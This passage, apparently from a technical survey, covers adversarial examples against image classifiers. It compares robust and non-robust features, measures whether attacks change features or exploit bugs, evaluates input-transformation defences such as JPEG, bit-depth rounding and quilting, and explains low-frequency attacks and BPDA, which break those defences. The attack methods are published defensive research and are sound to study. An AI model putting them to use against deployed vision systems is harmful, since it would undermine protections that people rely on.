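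Engstrom and colleagues disagreed with Nakkiran about how much of PGD's effect comes from features. Nakkiran had described PGD as leaking some feature information along with other changes. They pointed out that classifiers trained on their own shifted-label set rely more on the non-robust features than on the robust ones. Nakkiran's replication gave mixed results. With an L2 budget of 2.5, his classifier scored 33.2% on true labels and 27.3% on shifted ones, which agrees with their finding, but with an L∞ budget of 8/255 it scored 23.7% and 40.4%. Whether a new classifier relies more on robust or non-robust features evidently depends on how the attacker made the changes.

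### Other ways of training a network

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features should count as features. They argued that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training, and that a pattern that helps only a classifier trained on labels may be a shortcut specific to that method.

Li and colleagues used supervised models to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary supervised training, and the other three learn from images without labels: contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent altered copies of an image similarly; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which restores images corrupted by noise. They scored each label-free network by training a linear classifier on top of it. Each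 number below is an accuracy divided by the accuracy that the same training method reaches on the original images.

| Training method | Robust version | Non-robust version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.896 | 0.307 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 |

Non-robust features lose most of their usefulness outside supervised training, whereas robust features keep theirs. On CIFAR-10, non-robust features remain somewhat useful, since guessing would score only about 0.11 for a method that reaches 90% on the original photographs. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the non-robust version scored 0.645 under supervised training and at most 0.141 under the other three methods.

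Whether a pattern is a "real" feature in this broader sense matters little for the question of transformations, because an attacker who targets a supervised classifier can exploit whatever that classifier uses, including a shortcut. However, the three label-free methods resemble the proposed defences in that they all alter or corrupt images during training. This may suppress fragile patterns and so explain some of the drop, but the comparison can't establish that because the training goal changes at the same time.

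### Measuring whether an attack altered features

Nakkiran's work shows that both kinds of adversarial example exist within the same budget, but not which kind an ordinary attack tends to find. Crawford and colleagues developed a score for this in January 2026. For each classifier that they attack, they train four more with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights, and average the outputs of the four. They assume that such classifiers share the features of the data but not one another's quirks. The score for an original image x and its attacked version x′ is

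JS_Δ = JS( F(x), F(x′) ) / ρ

where F is the averaged output and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the outputs for ordinary images of the two classes involved. If an attack turns a dog into a "frog" with a score of 1, the other four classifiers see as much difference between the two versions as between a real dog and a real frog. A score near 0 means that they hardly respond to the attack, and Crawford and colleagues then call it a bug.

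The experiment used targeted PGD with 100 steps to attack four CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in different ways. The first number in each cell below is robust accuracy, and the second is the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10. A dash marks a combination that was not reported.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Ordinary training on "robust" data | Adversarial training |
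|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% / 64.3% | 79.1% / 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% / 39.6% | 7.5% / 16.2% | 42.2% / 40.3% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% / 14.5% | 0.7% / 3.8% | 9.3% / 30.9% | 78.8% / 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% / 0.2% | 0.6% / 0.2% | 2.0% / 9.6% | 61.6% / 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 14.2% / 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 1.4% / 3.5% |

Bugs account for most successful attacks on the ordinary classifier at 1/255 and almost none at 8/255. On street-number photographs, their share similarly fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. So at 8/255, the budget that most studies of defences use, an ordinary PGD attack on an undefended classifier mostly alters features, as the theory of Ilyas and colleagues would predict.

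Bugs still exist at 8/255, since the larger budget allows every change that 1/255 does, and Nakkiran found them for nearly every image when he looked. Crawford and colleagues suggest that PGD tends to find features instead because predictive patterns affect the loss most during training. If a transformation removed those patterns, the same search might find bugs.

One weakness of the score is that its cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues think that bugs and features lie on a continuum. Another is that a predictive pattern would count as a bug if only the attacked classifier happened to learn it. Crawford and colleagues did confirm that the score tracks what new classifiers can learn. When they repeated the shifted-label experiment, accuracy was 33.4% with ordinary PGD examples and 7.8% with examples built by Nakkiran's method. With random labels, it was 62.0% and 11.3%,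 respectively.

The second column of the table gives the results for sharpness-aware training, which removes bugs and leaves features alone. The method searches for weights that can be changed slightly with little harm. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 by more than half and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average L∞ change needed to alter the data features was 0.013 (a little over 3/255) with or without it, while adversarial training raised the figure to 0.051. At 8/255, the sharpness-aware classifier was as vulnerable to attack as the ordinary one. A transformation that disrupted only bugs would probably perform similarly, helping only in tests with a tiny budget.

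### Which attacks mild transformations undo

Crawford and colleagues also tested directly how transformations affect both kinds of adversarial example. They made one set of images by attacking an ordinary classifier with targeted PGD at 16/255, and a second set using Nakkiran's method with random targets. They then applied small random changes to the images: horizontal flips, crops, rotations of up to 2 degrees and colour shifts.

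After the transformation, 95.1% of the ordinary PGD examples still received the attacker's target label, and 4.5% went back to the true label. Of the examples built not to transfer, 3.9% kept the target label and 85.7% went back to the true one. The transformations therefore mostly undid bugs and left the non-robust features largely intact, which is the opposite of what the case for transformations requires.

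At a budget of 1/255, most successful attacks are bugs, so a slight jitter could restore most of the correct labels without removing any non-robust features.

An important limit of this test is that Crawford and colleagues had trained the classifier on images with the same flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts. This training favours features that survive those changes, so the classifier's non-robust features were likely to survive them too. A strong blur or heavy compression that the classifier had not been trained on might give a very different result. The budget of 16/255 may also have helped the ordinary examples by letting PGD push them well past the point at which the label changes. Nakkiran's method also has to meet constraints from about ten other classifiers (four in this case), and may leave its examples closer to that point. Crawford and colleagues did find that the loss around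 bugs has a sharp minimum, so even small random changes move an image out of it.

### Why "robust" training data fall short

The classifier in the third column of the table learned from images built with the method Ilyas and colleagues used to isolate robust features. At 8/255, its robust accuracy is 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. This gap suggests that the method did not remove the non-robust features.

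One possible explanation is that the original experiment overestimated robustness. Ilyas and colleagues had tried PGD with up to 2,500 steps, and a second attack objective, without reducing accuracy below about 48% at an L2 budget of 0.25. Li and colleagues tested their own version with AutoAttack, a standard set of different attacks. At an L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 15.71% under 1,000 steps of PGD but only 3.65% under AutoAttack. They suspect gradient masking, possibly because PGD is also used to construct the images. If so, part of the evidence that removing non-robust features confers robustness came from attacks failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

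Gradient masking can't be the whole explanation, because Crawford and colleagues found the collapse at 8/255 with PGD. Their budget was also more than three times the largest that Ilyas and colleagues tested, since changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74.

A classifier trained without non-robust features might still have many bugs, but these probably don't explain most of the successful attacks at 8/255, since only 9.6% of those attacks scored below 0.10. Crawford and colleagues concluded that the classifier had returned to using non-robust features. To check, they used the classifier to guide another round of image construction. The resulting images looked much more like those built with an ordinary network than those built with a robust one. They argue that a dataset doesn't determine which features a network will use, because features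 also depend on how the network processes the image, and a robust feature can contain useful non-robust ones.

Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, found that the constructed images can still be useful in training. When these images made up just 10% of each training batch, accuracy under PGD attacks rose greatly, and at 90%, clean accuracy fell by only about 4 points. Wang and Horne didn't use AutoAttack, so these gains may be too high for the same reason as the original ones. They also attacked the classifiers by rotating and shifting the images. Networks trained on the constructed data were more vulnerable to this than networks trained on ordinary photographs, so features that resist small pixel changes need not resist a change in position.

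### Removing one kind of feature without the other

Whether a procedure can remove only non-robust features depends on how they relate to robust ones. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, a non-robust feature may respond either to an artefact of the dataset that is unrelated to the object in the picture, or to a small part of a larger, recognisable pattern, such as a dog's nose. A procedure could in principle filter out an artefact without losing anything else, but removing the nose also removes some of the evidence that the picture shows a dog.

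The 2021 study tested whether robust and non-robust features are related by training classifiers on the mislabelled sets, from which they should learn only non-robust features, and testing them on images that should contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, a classifier trained on random labels would do no better than chance, and one trained on shifted labels would do worse. On CIFAR-10, the random-label classifier scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on test images built with robust networks, and the shifted-label classifier scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. On the nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%, the random-label classifier scored between 24.3% and 31.4%, and the shifted-label classifier between 21.8% and 24.4%.

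Most of these scores are well above chance, and the shifted labels rule out leakage, although on CIFAR-10 they do so only by a narrow margin. A bigger worry is that the test images may have contained ordinary non-robust features, because they came from the same kind of construction that Crawford and colleagues later found to let such features back in. The classifiers could then have used those features without any entanglement. Crawford and colleagues take the entanglement result as support for their explanation, and the two findings are consistent, but neither fully confirms the other.

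Stopping training early doesn't cleanly separate robust from non-robust features either. Wang and Horne found that the success of PGD attacks during training rose slightly until clean accuracy reached about 80%, then levelled off. They found no stage at which the network relied on robust features alone.

If entanglement is common, a weak filter leaves many of the small parts for the attacker to alter, and a stronger one deletes parts that the classifier needs to recognise the object. The checkerboard example in the opening section avoided this trade-off by design. Adversarial training doesn't have to delete anything from the image, because it penalises a network for relying on patterns in a way an attacker can exploit. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, it lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points.

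## Transforming finished adversarial images

A simple way to test a transformation is to build adversarial images against an unprotected classifier, transform them, and count how many the classifier then labels correctly. Much of the early optimism about transformations came from tests like this. Interpreting the results requires knowing what each transformation discards.

### What the standard transformations discard

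*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* tested five transformations on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels.

*Cropping and rescaling* cuts a square of 90 by 90 pixels from a random position and enlarges it to full size. The classifier processes 30 crops, and the defence averages its predictions. Each crop covers about 16% of the picture, so it loses most of the attacker's change, and rescaling enlarges the rest two and a half times. This helps if the attacker's change works only at its original position and scale. The method doesn't specifically target fine detail.

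*Bit-depth reduction* rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness values. To reduce an image to i bits, it multiplies pixel values between 0 and 1 by 2^i − 1, rounds them to whole numbers and divides by 2^i − 1. At 3 bits, this leaves eight values about 36 levels apart on the 0 to 255 scale. An attacker affects the output only by pushing a pixel past the midpoint between two allowed values. If brightness is evenly spread, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker do this to about 44% of pixels, changing each by about 36 levels. Rounding therefore erases the change in most pixels and can amplify it in the others. At 4 bits, the values are only 17 levels apart, and the attacker can change the rounded value of almost every pixel.

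*JPEG compression* divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns. It finds the weights, or coefficients, with the discrete cosine transform (DCT). For a square X of d by d pixels, the coefficient of the pattern with vertical frequency j₁ and horizontal frequency j₂ is

V(j₁, j₂) = N(j₁) · N(j₂) · Σ X(i₁, i₂) · cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/d] · cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/d]

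The sum runs over all pixels, and the factors N keep the L2 length unchanged. The pattern with both frequencies at zero is flat, and light and dark alternate faster as the frequencies rise. JPEG rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size, generally with larger steps for finer patterns, so many fine coefficients become zero. Suppose the step is 8 for the flat pattern and 50 for the finest one. If the finest coefficient was zero and the attacker changes it by 20, rounding removes the change. But brightening every pixel in the block by 8 levels shifts the flat coefficient by 64, which is eight steps, so this change survives.

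*Total variation minimisation* drops a random half of the pixels and reconstructs a smooth image from the rest. It looks for the image z that minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here x is the incoming image, and the mask M is 1 for each kept pixel and 0 for each dropped one, so the first term penalises differences from x only at the kept pixels. TV(z), the total variation, sums the L2 norms of the differences between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns in each colour channel. The constant λ, set to 0.03 in these experiments, sets the weight given to smoothness. Faint texture tends to disappear, but strong edges survive because flattening them would move z too far from the kept pixels.

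*Image quilting* rebuilds the picture from a store of one million patches, each 5 by 5 pixels, taken from clean training photographs. For each position, it uses the stored patch closest to the input patch or, in some experiments, one chosen at random from the ten closest. It then joins overlapping patches where the seams show least. No pixel that the attacker altered reaches the classifier, but the attacker can still influence which clean patches the method selects.

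### Results on ImageNet

The first experiment used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes images with small learned filters. The attacker knew its architecture and weights but not the transformation. There were four attacks:

- the one-step method that produced the panda example;
- an iterated version with ten steps;
- DeepFool, which repeatedly moves the image towards an estimate of the nearest boundary between classes;
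- the Carlini–Wagner attack, which seeks a small L2 change that alters the label.

Without a transformation, the one-step attack succeeded on 80% to 90% of images and the others on nearly all.

With predictions averaged over 30 crops, the network labelled 40% to 60% of the attacked images correctly. With total variation minimisation or quilting, it labelled 30% to 40% correctly. The upper limit was 76%, the network's accuracy on clean images without any transformation. Cropping may have done best partly because the network was trained on random crops but not on the other transformations.

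Retraining the network on transformed images greatly improved the results. With quilting, the retrained network withstood 80% to 90% of attacks. However, the researchers had built these adversarial images against the original network, without accounting for the transformation or the retraining. In another experiment, they built new images against the retrained networks, but still without accounting for the transformation. The table gives accuracy in per cent for changes averaging about 6% of the image's L2 norm.

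| Attack | Quilting, attack on original network | Quilting, attack on retrained network | Total variation, attack on retrained network | Cropping, attack on network trained with crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.07 | 69.66 | 66.29 | 65.41 |
| One-step | 65.45 | 39.55 | 31.37 | 49.52 |
| Iterated | 65.59 | 33.22 | 40.99 | 43.89 |
| DeepFool | 65.20 | 34.54 | 44.69 | 44.92 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 64.11 | 30.51 | 48.41 | 41.06 |

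Accuracy with quilting fell by 40% to just over 50% when the attacker switched to the retrained network, even though the quilting hadn't changed and the attacker still ignored it. Much of the success in the first column of results therefore came from the mismatch between the two networks rather than from quilting removing the attack.

The same paper reported that an adversarially trained network scored only 5.07% against the iterated attack and 1.84% against DeepFool. The paper acknowledges that this comparison favoured the transformations, because the attackers they faced didn't know the whole defence. Later attacks that took the transformations into account defeated them.

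### Feature squeezing and the choice of attack

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used transformations to detect adversarial images. Their detector compares the classifier's predictions for an image and for "squeezed" copies of it, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. They tested it with eleven attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. It caught 98% of adversarial images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false alarms on about 5% of legitimate images.

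They did not recommend using a single squeezer as a defence. For example, if the squeezer rounds every pixel to black or white, an attacker can submit a picture that looks uniformly grey, with pixels at 0.49 and 0.51, which rounding turns into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker wants.

Their tests of individual squeezers show how much the result depends on the attack. The table gives the accuracy of MobileNet, a small convolutional network, on ImageNet. The basic iterative method is PGD without a random starting point. One of the two Carlini–Wagner attacks minimises the L2 size of the change, and the other minimises the number of changed pixels. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it.

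| Squeezer | Clean images | Basic iterative method | Carlini–Wagner, L2 | Carlini–Wagner, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 68.0% | 4% | 84% | 38% |
| Median smoothing, 2×2 | 65.4% | 28% | 81% | 85% |
| Median smoothing, 3×3 | 62.1% | 41% | 77% | 81% |

Each attack column covers 100 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, which is why its figures can exceed clean accuracy.

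Rounding to 4 bits appears to be an excellent defence against the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack but useless against the basic iterative method. The iterative method's largest change to any pixel averaged only 0.004 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.019 for Carlini–Wagner. But it altered nearly every value in the image, and its total L2 change was about twice as large. It also left the classifier 99.7% confident in the wrong label, compared with 76% for Carlini–Wagner. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, so its images probably lie just past the class boundary, where a slight disturbance can bring them back. A high rate of restored labels may therefore mean only that the attack changed the image no more than it needed to.

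How well a transformation works also depends on the shape of the adversarial change. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 4 bits restored 7% of the Carlini–Wagner L0 examples, while 2×2 median smoothing restored 88%. This attack makes large changes to a few pixels. Rounding preserves those changes, but a median filter removes them as specks.

If transforming an adversarial image restores its original label, that particular change was fragile, but other changes within the budget may not be. Fragility also doesn't show that the attack relied on non-robust features, since Crawford and colleagues found that mild transformations undo bugs far more often than they undo changes that use those features.

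### The cost in clean accuracy

Filtering also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Xu and colleagues tested filters without retraining the classifier and found that 3×3 median smoothing reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet by 7.6 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.84% to 93.11% with 4-bit rounding and to 89.29% with 2×2 median smoothing. Rounding handwritten digits to pure black and white lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, presumably because the originals are almost black and white already.

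Retraining doesn't fully restore accuracy on clean images. The retrained ResNet-50 networks in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* scored between 65% and 70%, compared with 76% for the original. Quilting without retraining also severely reduced clean accuracy, although the network's accuracy under attack hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured how much accuracy networks lose when only fine detail is removed. They trained networks with a *low-pass filter* applied to the input images, which deletes all patterns above a chosen frequency. On CIFAR-10, a filter that kept about 22% of the frequency components lowered accuracy from 96.26% to 92.35%. On ImageNet, one that kept only 4% lowered it from 76.23% to 70.82%. A classifier can thus do without most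 fine detail with a moderate drop in accuracy. Whether removing that detail also makes the classifier robust depends on whether attacks need it.

### Where in the spectrum attacks operate

Some evidence supports the idea that non-robust features lie in fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on images that kept only high frequencies. The classifiers reached more than 50% accuracy using patterns almost invisible to people. Yin and colleagues suggested that these patterns are related to the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. Classifiers trained on images reduced to blobs of colour still scored above 30%, so coarse patterns are predictive too.

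To see which frequencies an attack changes, they ran PGD, subtracted each original image from its adversarial version and measured the frequencies in the difference. For a normally trained network, the changes were spread roughly evenly across the spectrum. Photographs have most of their contrast in low frequencies, so an even spread looks like fine noise next to them. For an adversarially trained network, the changes were concentrated in low frequencies, much like the contrast in photographs.

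This kind of measurement describes only the changes that one attack found. Yin and colleagues warned that the statistics depend on how the attacker makes the change. For instance, PGD with an L∞ budget keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and the abrupt jumps between plus and minus signs add high frequencies even when the gradient is smooth.

Yin and colleagues also added single wave patterns to images, without any optimisation. The ordinary network was sensitive to waves of all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some waves with an L2 size of 15.7 reduced accuracy to below 30%. A budget of 8/255 allows an L2 size of at most 12.2, reached by changing every value by 8 levels, but an optimised change can be much smaller than an arbitrary wave and still cause errors. They concluded that an attacker who searched among low frequencies would easily find harmful changes, and that JPEG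 and other methods of removing high frequencies should not be expected to stop a determined attack.

### Attacks restricted to low frequencies

Guo, Frank and Weinberger had already run such a search in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018). They applied the DCT to the whole image and let the Carlini–Wagner attack change only the lowest-frequency coefficients, by discarding the rest of the gradient at each step. They attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

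| Coefficients the attacker may change | Success rate | Mean squared change per value |
|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 | 100% | 0.0000278 |
| Lowest 2,352 | 100% | 0.0000694 |
| Lowest 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 |
| Lowest 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 |

The attack still succeeded on every image when it could change only one coefficient in 64. The mean squared change was 2.5 times as large, so the L2 distance was about 1.6 times as large, close to the two-thirds increase in the earlier linear example. An ideal low-pass filter that kept these 2,352 coefficients would leave the attacker's change intact. But it would also alter the underlying photograph, so the table doesn't give the exact budget needed against a filtered classifier.

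Guo and colleagues then used the boundary attack, which needs no gradients, on classifiers protected by JPEG at quality 75 or by rounding to 3 bits. The attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. The standard version, which tries random noise of all frequencies, made no progress against either defence in 30,000 queries. When they restricted the noise to low frequencies, the attack reduced the average mean squared change to about 0.001 on both, without knowledge of the transformation.

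Harmful changes of that size existed in both cases and only the choice of noise differed, so the standard version failed because its search did not find them. But the changes were fairly large. A mean squared change of 0.001 corresponds to an L2 size of 12.3, about the maximum possible under a per-pixel limit of 8/255, and the attack could change individual pixels by more than 8 levels.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested the four best defences from a 2017 competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Each places a transformation in front of the classifier:

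- a trained denoising network;
- random resizing and padding;
- a combination of shearing, shifting, zooming and rotation;
- median smoothing.

They put each transformation in front of the same adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. They built untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255 against the classifier alone, then applied the transformation to the finished images. The design matches that of the 2017 ImageNet experiments, except that some of the attacks could change only the lowest 18% of the frequency components.

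Low-frequency attacks did far better than unrestricted ones against the transformations. They succeeded as often against the competition-winning denoiser as with no transformation. The attackers could do this without knowing anything about the defence, by choosing changes of a kind that it tends to preserve.

The improvement might have come from the smaller search space, since the attack had fewer coefficients to adjust. To check, Sharma and colleagues restricted other attacks to the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies, and all did worse than the low-frequency attack. Using low frequencies gave no advantage against an ordinarily trained classifier without a transformation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the defences had reduced vulnerability at other frequencies but left it almost unchanged at low ones.

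Low-frequency changes at 16/255 were visible, though people could still tell what the picture showed. A claim of robustness at the stated budget has to cover these attacks because they are within it, even though a defender might argue that they are easier for a person to notice.

These experiments show which changes fool a classifier, but not whether those changes carry information about the classes. Some low-frequency attacks could instead exploit bugs in the classifier. Training new classifiers on the attacked images with shifted labels, as Ilyas and colleagues did with ordinary PGD examples, would help settle this.

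### Differences between datasets and networks

The idea that adversarial changes are fine-grained noise fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) measured how strongly a classifier's output responds to each frequency in a PGD perturbation. For ordinarily trained networks, the response was concentrated in high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and in low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and TinyImageNet. The same trends appeared with a second convolutional architecture and with L2 attacks.

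In another experiment, they divided the frequencies into four bands and trained networks on images with part of one band missing. Dropping 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Dropping nearly all of the highest band had little or no effect on accuracy on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Classifiers hardly use the finest detail in these two datasets, so a filter that removes only that detail barely reduces accuracy but also gives little protection.

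Maiya and colleagues also criticised using blur to test the high-frequency theory. A proper comparison would also block low frequencies, but this removes so much information about the label that the classifier may fail for that reason alone. To avoid this problem, they restricted the attack to certain frequencies and left the image unfiltered. With a budget of 4/255, low-frequency changes on the ImageNet-based sets were imperceptible, so the visibility that Sharma and colleagues noted at 16/255 can be avoided.

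Sharma and colleagues had also found that CIFAR-10 behaved differently. Attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network succeeded 54.6% of the time with all frequencies available, but only 26.5% of the time when restricted to the lowest 4 by 4 of the 32 by 32 frequency components. They attributed this to the images' small size, which leaves little room for a varied spectrum. However, when Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images and trained new networks, the response was similar to that for the larger versions. This suggests that the dataset's content matters more than the number of pixels.

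*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that even networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sensitive to low frequencies as well as high ones. Perturbations still did considerable damage after the researchers filtered out either end of the spectrum. On TinyImageNet, the vulnerability was mainly at low frequencies, as Maiya and colleagues had found. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) cites evidence that attacks can improve by targeting both ends together, and treats the relationship between frequency and learning as unresolved.

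*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its architecture and training method as well as the dataset. The experiments by Guo, Sharma, Yin, Maiya and their colleagues all used convolutional networks, so their figures may not carry over to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. A filter for a transformer would therefore need its own frequency measurements.

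## Attacks that optimise through a fixed transformation

To find out whether any harmful change survives a transformation T, an attacker has to include T in the search. At each step, the attacker computes the loss on T(x+δ), the image the classifier receives, and adjusts δ to raise that loss. If T is smooth, as a blur is, ordinary PGD can do this with exact gradients. Rounding and JPEG compression need an extra technique.

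### Replacing the backward pass

Software for neural networks computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs from the image to the loss. The backward pass returns from the loss to the image and multiplies the derivatives of all the steps along the way. For a defended model, the chain rule gives

∇ₓ L(f(T(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = T(x)

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of T, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each input pixel on each output pixel. For rounding, J is zero except at the thresholds between allowed values, where it is undefined, so the classifier's own gradient is lost however steep it is. JPEG has the same problem because it rounds its coefficients. So does image quilting, because a tiny change to a patch rarely changes which stored patch is closest.

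*Backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA), which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced, runs the real transformation in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth stand-in in the backward pass only. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. It suits most defensive transformations because their output is meant to resemble their input. The derivative of the identity is 1, so J disappears from the formula:

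∇ₓ L(f(T(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = T(x)

The attacker transforms the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, and uses that gradient to take a PGD step from the untransformed image. As usual, PGD then projects the result back into the perturbation budget.

The researchers found that using the smooth stand-in for T in both the forward and backward passes made the attack far weaker or useless, because the optimiser was then attacking a different model. BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly wrong. But these errors can't create a false success, since the attacker checks the final image on the real defended model. BPDA fails against some transformations, such as the multi-step one in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, where the approximation errors accumulate.

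### A worked example with 3-bit rounding

With 3-bit rounding, the allowed values lie about 36.4 brightness levels apart. A pixel at level 85 rounds to 73, and the next threshold is just above 91. Suppose the classifier's gradient points towards a brighter pixel, the budget is 8/255, and each PGD step is 2 levels. The true gradient through the rounding is zero, so PGD never moves the pixel if it uses that gradient. With BPDA, the first three steps move the pixel to 87, 89 and 91, which all still round to 73, so the classifier's input doesn't change. The fourth step moves it to 93, which rounds to 109, so a change of 8 levels in the original image changes the classifier's input by 36.

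The attacker can move a pixel at level 75 anywhere from 67 to 83, but it will still round to 73.

At this budget, if pixel values are evenly spread, about 44% of pixels are close enough to a threshold to cross it. Only half of those, about 22% of all pixels, can cross in the direction the attacker wants, and each jumps by about 36.4 levels. The average useful change is therefore 0.22 × 36.4 = 8 levels per pixel, the same as without rounding. This is also why the identity is a good stand-in for rounding. Rounding has no useful slope at any single pixel, but over a whole image its output rises, on average, by as much as its input.

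Knowing the thresholds helps even more when the budget limits the L2 size of the change, because the attacker can leave most pixels alone. For a linear classifier with weights of equal size, suppose the attacker moves only the useful 22% of pixels, each just far enough to cross its threshold. Rounding enlarges these changes, whereas it erases most of a perturbation made without knowing the thresholds. The score therefore shifts as much as if every pixel had moved by 8 levels without rounding, but the L2 size of the attacker's change is less than a third as large.

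Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured how well rounding protects against BPDA. Their stand-in for rounding was an average of the allowed values that gave more weight to those closest to the pixel's value. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255 and 40 attack steps. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

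| Allowed values per colour channel | Classifier trained on original images | Classifier retrained on rounded images |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% / 4.20% | – |
| 16 | 92.71% / 6.72% | 94.22% / 13.84% |
| 8 | 83.66% / 9.12% | 92.27% / 28.13% |
| 2 | 38.30% / 18.05% | 80.38% / 46.44% |

Without retraining, 3-bit rounding raises accuracy under attack by about 5 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by 11. The retrained classifier does noticeably better, so here it evidently didn't just learn new fragile patterns. But the attack budget is only 2/255, which lets about 11% of evenly spread pixel values cross a rounding threshold when there are eight values, compared with 44% at 8/255. For an adversarially trained classifier tested at 8/255, rounding to eight values raised accuracy under attack only from 45.50% to 46.80%. All the figures under attack are upper limits on robust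 accuracy, since a better attack could lower them.

### Attacks on the 2017 transformations

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* reported more than 60% accuracy for its strongest defences against attackers who ignored the transformation. *Obfuscated Gradients* reproduced those results with a different ImageNet classifier, InceptionV3, which scores 78% on clean images, and then attacked each transformation separately. For bit-depth reduction and JPEG, the attack used BPDA with the identity function. Cropping is random but has a usable gradient, so averaging over many random crops was enough. Total variation minimisation and quilting required both BPDA and averaging.

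The attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class for each image, which is harder than an untargeted attack. Against the strongest defence, every attack reached its target class, and accuracy fell to 0%.

This happened at the smallest budget that the 2017 paper had considered, a normalised L2 distance of 0.01, which means the change is 1% as long as the image when both are treated as vectors. *Obfuscated Gradients* also gives the budget as a root-mean-square change per value, but states it as 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in a table. The 0.05 can't be right, because pixel values run from 0 to 1. The root-mean-square value of an image is therefore at most 1, and that of a change 1% as long is at most 0.01. The table's 0.005 is about 1.3 brightness levels.

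These transformations therefore left enough exploitable signal for an attacker to choose the label with a very faint change. Accuracy had earlier stayed above 60% because the attackers hadn't looked for such changes. The transformations may still have removed some of the signal. If one of them had raised the smallest successful distance from, say, 0.002 to 0.008, a test at 0.01 would still have recorded 100% success. The result also doesn't show whether the surviving signal consisted of non-robust features or bugs.

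The same study attacked *thermometer encoding*, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten positions, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers meant it to break up the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. Because the encoding jumps from one pattern to the next, they had to devise their own attack. A CIFAR-10 classifier using the encoding kept 50% accuracy against that attack at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. BPDA, which replaced each jump with a gradual ramp, cut accuracy to 1% at half that budget and to 0% at the full budget.

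The designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The model had been trained only on adversarial examples from the designers' weaker attack, so a transformation that hides the gradient can also make adversarial training less effective.

### When rounding does stop every attack

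Rounding can give real protection on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Nearly all the pixels are close to black or white, so if T rounds each one to pure black or pure white, an attacker with a moderate perturbation budget can push very few across the threshold.

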